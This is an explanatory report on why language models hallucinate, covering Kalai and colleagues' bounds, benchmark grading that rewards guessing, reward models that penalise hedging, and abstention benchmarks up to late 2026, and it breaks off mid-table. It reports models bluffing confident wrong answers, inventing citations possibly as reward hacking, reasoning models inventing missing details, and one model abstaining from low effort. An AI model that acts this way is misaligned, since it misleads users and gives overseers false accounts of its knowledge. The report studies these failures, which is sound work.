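Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as those giving a person's birthday. Some are valid (the set V) and the rest are errors (the set E). Suppose that the training text contains no errors. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. The theorem is

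$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their share of the training text.

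The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as the test contains it. If the model rejects valid statements, some of the training text consists of statements to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. A model that matches the training text overall must give statements below this cut-off a total probability close to their share of the training text. Valid statements can account for only a little of that total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

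A model that misjudges 10% of the test therefore has an error rate of at least 20% minus the two corrections. For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of calibration, but it compares the model with its training text rather than its confidence with its accuracy. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. This explains why Kalai and colleagues say a model should be poorly calibrated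 after post-training. A model can depart from its training text by abstaining more often while its confidence still matches its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to judge the spelling of words that rarely appear in its training text, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can learn only the ones in that text. Its error rate on birthdays therefore depends on how often it has to produce one that wasn't there.

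Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item will be one not seen before, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the birthday appears nowhere in the other nine. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new. In general, the estimate is the share of mentions that are the only mention of a person's birthday, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, or sr.

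For people outside the training text, the model can only guess. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the proof uses the fact that training never touched these people's birthdays, so one can imagine drawing the correct dates after training has finished. On average, the model then misjudges half of the test items about them. The theorem doubles that half, so the error rate is at least about the share of unseen people, which the singleton rate estimates. For N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

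$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model with δ = 0 can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. It needs a lot of data to be useful, however. With one million examples, the term that allows for chance would be almost 12 percentage points.

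Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The model that achieves 20.1% memorises every date it has seen. For people whose dates it has not seen, it abstains as often as writers do in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Copying how often writers abstain does not teach the model when to abstain, because writers abstain over gaps in their own knowledge, and the model's gaps are different.

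The theory fits some familiar behaviour. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since training text repeats capitals many times, but they often get a date wrong if it appeared only in a single obituary. The theory explains invented references less well. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and elsewhere, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Rarity also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3, in ten attempts, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model reads tokens, not letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and gets it right. The singleton rate therefore gives a minimum for errors on arbitrary facts, and other causes add to it.

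The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The newer version allows any set of statements to count as errors, provided the training text contains none of them. Real training text contains errors, which a model can copy, so real error rates may be higher than the bound.

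All of this applies to base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. In a talk on the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala adds that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. It has not done so, and this needs a separate explanation.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses

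Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to benchmarks, which usually score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will get about ten right, so it will rank above a model that abstains on all of them and gets no points. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

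To find out how common such grading is, they examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know". Language models used as graders also sometimes accept wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but the researchers chose them for their influence. Some less prominent benchmarks reward abstention.

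OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. If the penalty for an error is more than about one twenty-fifth of the credit for a right answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher overall. If the penalty equals the credit, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, so both would do better to abstain on every question.

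The *Nature* article repeats the comparison with default settings, and the newer model, there called GPT-5-mini, was even more cautious. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2% right. Ordinary accuracy with default settings had therefore ranked o4-mini first, even though GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more questions correctly.

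The same figures show how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When it was pushed to answer instead, its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being pushed.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. Their "open-rubric" evaluations include the scoring rule for errors and abstentions in the prompt. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. A model then maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The threshold is the same when a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention earns 0.

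Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, but telling a language model the penalty is new. A model that isn't told has to guess the penalty, and it can't do best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. When the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. Testers can then check whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises.

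In February 2026 the researchers used SimpleQA and four leading models of the time to test which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. With the check, the model answers each question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it, and k is the penalty for an error.

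| Model | Penalty not stated, k = 0 | Penalty not stated, k = 1 | Penalty stated, k = 0 | Penalty stated, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

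The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also removed some right answers, so accuracy fell (first column). A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. Claude Opus 4.5 is most disadvantaged by grading on accuracy alone. It abstained on about a third of the questions without being told to and came last on accuracy, but it beat GPT-5 and Grok 4 when wrong answers carried a penalty of 1.

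With the penalty stated, the check improved every score. At k = 0, where abstentions earn nothing, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer could do that under ordinary grading too. At k = 1, the check helped whether or not the model was told the penalty, so most of the incentive to adopt it comes from penalising errors rather than from stating the penalty. Stating the penalty did help models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

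Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, and report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. The models still answered far too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

### Raters and reward models prefer confidence

Benchmark grading can explain why a model answers when it should abstain. It explains less well why the model leaves out "I think", because a grader who checks only whether a date is right may accept it with or without the hedge. The rewards used in post-training are a more likely cause of this omission. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to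 train the language model.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scores different wordings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with strengthening words (such as "I'm certain") 0.82, and statements with weakening words (such as "I think") −1.86. Models trained with RLHF used more strengthening than weakening words, while base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite. In the human comparisons behind such training, raters marked down weakening words but did not favour strengthening ones, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected. This bias against hedging fits the unhedged tone of many chatbot errors.

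Stated confidence scores have a similar effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to the ends of replies and found that reward models gave higher ratings to replies with high scores. The reward models it describes are small and openly available, and large companies may have better ones.

Reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them against the ranking an unbiased model should give, from best to worst: a direct right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, a direct wrong answer. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives the same ranking. But all the reward models tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Correcting the reward models reduced the bias in all of them, so developers can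 address it without changing any benchmark.

### Does benchmark grading really shape training?

Developers don't usually train a model on the benchmarks they report, so the link between grading and behaviour is indirect. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, methods and finished models, and so select models that guess. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would penalise a useful check, but not that any developer dropped one for that reason.

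There is also some evidence that the pressure is not overwhelming. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on many questions. Anthropic has also reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether post-training teaches models to invent citations because answers with sources look better to anyone who doesn't check them. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The models invented citations at a rate of 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models but not in base models. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations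 and not whether they existed, preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

These results fit the idea that rewards cause models to invent citations, but another prediction, which Naboulsi had registered in advance, failed. The rise was not greatest where inventing a citation is most tempting. Post-trained models may also invent citations simply because they have learned to do what users ask. Naboulsi concludes that the link to reward is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

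### Would better grading be enough?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always continue the text and so can't withhold an answer. In their view, its probabilities measure how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model has the relevant knowledge, so they can't be used to decide when to abstain. On this account, changing the incentives may reduce guessing but doesn't remove its cause. They propose an outside check, the "Licensing Oracle", which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments, it prevented all false answers.

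The argument's conclusion is too strong, because a transformer can produce "I don't know" just as it produces any other text. GPT-5-mini's abstentions also tracked its knowledge. It was right on 43% of the answers it chose to give, but on about 9% of those it gave only when instructed to answer. The signal behind that difference is useful for deciding when to abstain, whatever one calls it. An oracle can check answers only against the facts someone has stored in it.

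Kalai and colleagues had already answered the general claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a program that has a database and a calculator. The example shows that a system can avoid hallucination, but not that a general chatbot can do so and still answer most of what people ask. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case if they mean that grading cannot supply information a model lacks. The four models that scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 had been given the rules and still misjudged how likely they were to be correct.

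Better benchmarks also would not change the reward models. A developer could adopt open rubrics, find that its model abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer, and still train it on ratings that give lower scores to answers containing "I think". Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore do well on every open rubric and still lack a good rule for ordinary questions, where it must work out for itself how much an error would matter.

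### Would users accept the abstentions?

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who objected that, by OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the replies would be "I don't know", and said, "Nobody would use something that did that".

The 52% figure comes from SimpleQA, where a typical question is which years Santa Anna was vice president. People asking a chatbot for a recipe or help with a letter would see far fewer abstentions. Even on the hard questions, users would lose less than the figure suggests, because most of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

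Kalai and colleagues don't answer the commenter directly, but in their experiment, telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess cut its abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%. This suggests that users who want a guess can ask for one. Most won't ask, so what they see depends on the developer's default. A developer that expects to lose customers over "I don't know" has a reason to set a low confidence threshold for answering, even if every benchmark penalises errors.

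## How well do current models abstain in benchmark tests?

Benchmarks test abstention in two main ways. Some, such as the large AbstentionBench, contain questions that have no answer or leave out information needed to answer them, and the model should identify the problem. Others, such as AA-Omniscience, contain hard factual questions that all have answers, and the model should answer the ones it can get right and abstain on the rest. The testing company Artificial Analysis updates AA-Omniscience as new models come out.

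The best models of late 2026 score far higher on AA-Omniscience than those of a year earlier. But they differ greatly in how readily they abstain, so which one ranks first depends on how heavily the scoring penalises wrong answers.

### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some are questions that a model should answer, so it can't earn a perfect score by abstaining on everything.

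The questions that call for abstention fall into six categories. Some have no known answer, such as unsolved problems. Others contain a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"), concern facts that may have changed since the model's training, or depend on personal opinion. The last two categories are questions that are unclear and questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. For example, nobody can answer "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" without knowing the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from well-known benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question.

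A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Its instructions define abstention broadly to include admitting ignorance, asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, or giving an answer with enough caveats.

The benchmark then measures recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were on such questions. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 15 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/75, or 80%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 69%.

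Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so the usual error was answering when they should have abstained. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient from MediQ's multiple-choice questions, and the models still chose an answer.

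Model size made little difference to recall. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had average recall of 66%, 64% and 68%. These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

### Reasoning models did worse

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

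| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Recall fell by 24 percentage points on average, about a third of its original level. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. The models often invented a missing detail and solved the resulting problem. They expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so they sometimes left a doubt out of the reply.

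The researchers suspect that training rewards are responsible, because developers usually train reasoning models on problems with a checkable answer, where only a definite answer can earn a reward. Their most direct test found only a small effect. It used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, so not all reasoning models abstain as rarely as the two in the table.

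*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found a pattern similar to the main result when it tested whether models that plan a robot's actions abstain if an instruction doesn't fit the scene in an image. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, size again had little effect, and higher reasoning effort reduced abstention. Across six models from several companies, abstention averaged 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to more than one object, such as any of several cups.

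Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding a prompt describing the situations that call for abstention raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. Some of the failures therefore come from the models' default behaviour rather than an inability to recognise these situations.

### Newer models on unanswerable questions

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a training method, reports AbstentionBench results for three frontier models from late 2025. The table gives each model's recall on one dataset from each of six categories.

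| Questions calling for abstention | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Text omits the answer and invites a stereotype | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Controversial | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Unanswerable mathematics problem | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer changed after training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

All three models usually abstained when a question had no known answer or was a matter of opinion. They failed to abstain on a third or more of the questions with false premises and on nearly as large a share of the unanswerable mathematics problems. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset. With 14 controversial questions, each one changes a model's score by about seven percentage points, so the differences between models in that row mean little.

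The last row may be unfair to the newer models. Kirichenko and colleagues built that dataset by finding answers that changed between October and December 2024, after the models they tested had been trained. A model trained on later text could give the correct new answer, but the benchmark would still count that as a failure to abstain. Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on this dataset and the highest accuracy on its answerable questions (81.8%), as one would expect from a model trained on more recent text.

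Several models from late 2026 do well when the answer form includes a way to abstain. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models tools for studying satellite images and let them reply "insufficient evidence" to any question. On questions where the evidence was insufficient, ten models gave that reply in at least 30 of 36 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but the older Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

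GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions that required recognising something in the images, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-6 Astra and two related models abstained on these questions, they had usually made two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image. When they answered, they had typically made five to ten. Many of these abstentions therefore had more to do with low effort than with missing evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 treated giving up without an attempt as a violation.

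### Questions with an answer the model may not know

In SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, each question has a single answer. OpenAI researchers released it in 2024, and its graders mark a reply right, wrong or not attempted. Besides accuracy, its creators used the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and an F-score that combines the two as a harmonic mean. For N questions, of which the model attempts A and gets C right, the F-score is

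$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{N}{C} + \frac{A}{C}} = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

An additional answer with probability p of being right adds, on average, 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score whenever p is above F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.4 gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. This threshold is lower for weaker models, and it can't exceed 50% because F can't exceed 1.

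SimpleQA also suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted this idea, with a penalty equal to the credit for a right answer. GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The researchers kept questions that only an expert would be likely to answer and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The model under test can't search the web and is told to give only the answer or, if it doesn't know, to say so, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

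A second model grades each reply. For c right answers, p partly right ones, i wrong ones and a abstentions, the two main scores besides accuracy are

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it rewards answering when the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. People can easily misread it as the share of answers that are wrong.

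The following invented results for 100 questions show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 35 | 5 | 25 | 88% | 37% |
| Model B | 52 | 13 | 35 | 39 | 27% | 20% |

Model A leads on accuracy, but Model B scores higher when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Model A answers 30 more questions than Model B, getting 8 more right and 22 more wrong.

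When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate (36%) but had the highest index score, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a later version, which would lower the chance of being right at which answering is worthwhile to one in three.

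The same split between accuracy and hallucination rate appeared after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 took the top two places for accuracy in Artificial Analysis's standings, at 57% and 56% on different settings, but wasn't among the three entries with the lowest hallucination rates. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%.

### Scores in late 2026

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the best index on the original 6,000 questions had risen from 4.8 to 44 by the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra held the top score, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Much of the improvement came from greater knowledge, since the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67%.

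The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own because readers may mistake it for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, or about one in four of those it attempted.

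Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had slightly lower accuracy, at 65.4%, and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers were both about 1.8 points higher, so the index stayed level. If each wrong answer cancelled out three right ones, the older model would be ahead by more than three points. Claude Opus 5 changed similarly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answers more often when unsure.

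In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the benchmark, without the questions that had become too easy. Its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The published scores, including a hallucination rate of 11%, imply that Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. As with the invented models above, which one ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead if the penalty is more than about half the credit for a right answer, and Fable 5.1 is ahead if it is less.

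A model can also have a very low hallucination rate but know little. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate in the new version, at 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably abstains on nearly everything, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

### Multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain

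*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain because they detect a problem with the question or simply because they are cautious. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on published Arctic research and gave eight models two versions of each. In one version, the options were the right answer, three wrong answers and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

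The table gives results for four of the models as percentages of questions. The figures for right and wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates in the paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Abstained after removal of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 31 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 26 | 47 |
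| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55 | 38 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57 | 42 | 0 | 15 | 2 |

Ranking these four models by accuracy gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. ChatGPT Astra abstained on almost two thirds of the questions that had a right answer available, but about nine in ten of the answers it gave were right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had the same option to abstain and hardly ever used it, so offering the option is not enough to make every model cautious.

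Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for just two, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that a high abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a model has detected that the right answer is missing.

The average makes the cautious models look worse than they are, because removing the correct answer can't make a model abstain more on questions where it already abstained for not knowing the answer. It is fairer to compare the rise in each model's abstentions with the number of questions it had answered correctly before the removal. The rise was about a third of that number for ChatGPT Astra, a quarter for Fable 5.1 and one thirtieth for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Even a third is poor, because a model that knows an answer should notice when it isn't among the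 options. Some of the questions may also be faulty, since language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample.

### How graders affect the scores

Kirichenko and colleagues report that the judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time, though Pan and colleagues give the figure as 82.3%. The judge identified 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were labelled correctly. The test used about 150 replies, all from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it didn't cover the reasoning models behind the benchmark's best-known result. The judge is also told whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias its decisions about borderline replies. Errors of this size probably can't account for a drop of 24 points, but they could easily change the ranking of models two or three points apart.

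The definition of abstention can affect a model's measured abstention rate more than the judge's mistakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) counted one open model's abstentions in two ways. A grader classified 20% of its replies as abstentions, but only 1% met a rule requiring an explicit declaration of abstention.

Hedged answers are the hardest to grade, because most graders have no separate category for them. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, the question is who proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model answers that it doesn't know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, who is the right answer. The grader must mark this as not attempted, although the user has learned something useful. "I think it was Goldman" would presumably count as wrong, just like "It was Goldman". In AbstentionBench, that hedged reply could count as an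 abstention if the judge considered the hedge strong enough. None of these benchmarks can therefore test OpenAI's ranking, in which a hedged error is better than a confident one.

The questions also differ from what people usually ask a chatbot. Jackson and colleagues chose difficult questions, wrote them all in English and did not allow searching, so a model that gets 22% of them wrong will make far fewer errors on everyday questions. Each test ends after one reply. Pan and colleagues point out that in a real conversation, a model might ask for the missing information or give a partial answer.

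Safety filters make the scores of some recent models harder to interpret. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its main set of benchmarks on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so Fable 5's score is partly based on Opus 4.8's answers. Without this fallback, Fable 5 might have refused some of those questions. Under the grading instructions, a refusal counts as "not attempted", so a model that declines a question about a virus as harmful gets the same mark as one that says it doesn't know the answer.

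## Do longer reasoning and web search remove the need to abstain?

AA-Omniscience requires models to answer from memory, but many chatbots can search the web, and the leading ones can reason at length before they reply. These abilities reduce the need to abstain on some questions. A model that doesn't know a painter's birthplace may find it in one search, and careful working can correct a bad guess at a sum. Other questions can't be answered however long the model reasons or searches, and in several experiments both abilities made models less likely to abstain on them.

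### What a search can and cannot supply

An unsure model that can search has an alternative to guessing or abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. A model that is 30% sure of a birthplace would average −1.8 by guessing, so without search it should abstain. If a search would make it 95% likely to be right, searching and then answering would average 0.8, minus the points deducted for searching. Searching is therefore better than abstaining if the deduction is less than 0.8.

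A web search can't answer "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" At best, it can confirm that the question has no answer. Even when a question has an answer, the sources may not contain it, or they may conflict. If one page puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million, the model can't give a single figure even though it has found relevant evidence.

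### Searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. It matched the two halves for length and subject. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is unanswerable because Georgia could mean the country or the US state, while "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" is answerable. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to ten searches of Wikipedia.

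Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the abstention rate from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. Still, search didn't help most of these models abstain, and they answered about half of the unanswerable questions.

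To count unnecessary searches, the researchers took the correct replies and removed their searches one at a time, starting with the last, to find the fewest that still gave a correct reply. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%, or about one unneeded search for every four questions. The measure relies on hindsight, since it isn't possible to tell in advance that a search will add nothing. It also leaves out questions the models got wrong.

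The researchers therefore relied mainly on the cost of each correct reply, counting a correct abstention as correct:

$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct replies}}$$

The cost of answering a question includes the tokens the model generates, the tokens it reads and the searches it makes, each weighted to reflect typical prices. Raising the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 3 searches to 19 almost doubled this cost, while accuracy across both kinds of question fell from 60.85% to 60.05%.

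Models that search the web still answer some unanswerable questions, partly because people write about what they know and few pages state that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign of a problem with the question. When all the documents did, models abstained about 90% of the time or more, and when none did, they abstained less than 20% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, because people are more likely to have written about an obvious problem.

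Xie and colleagues then tried four fixes on six of the models.

| Fix | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct reply |
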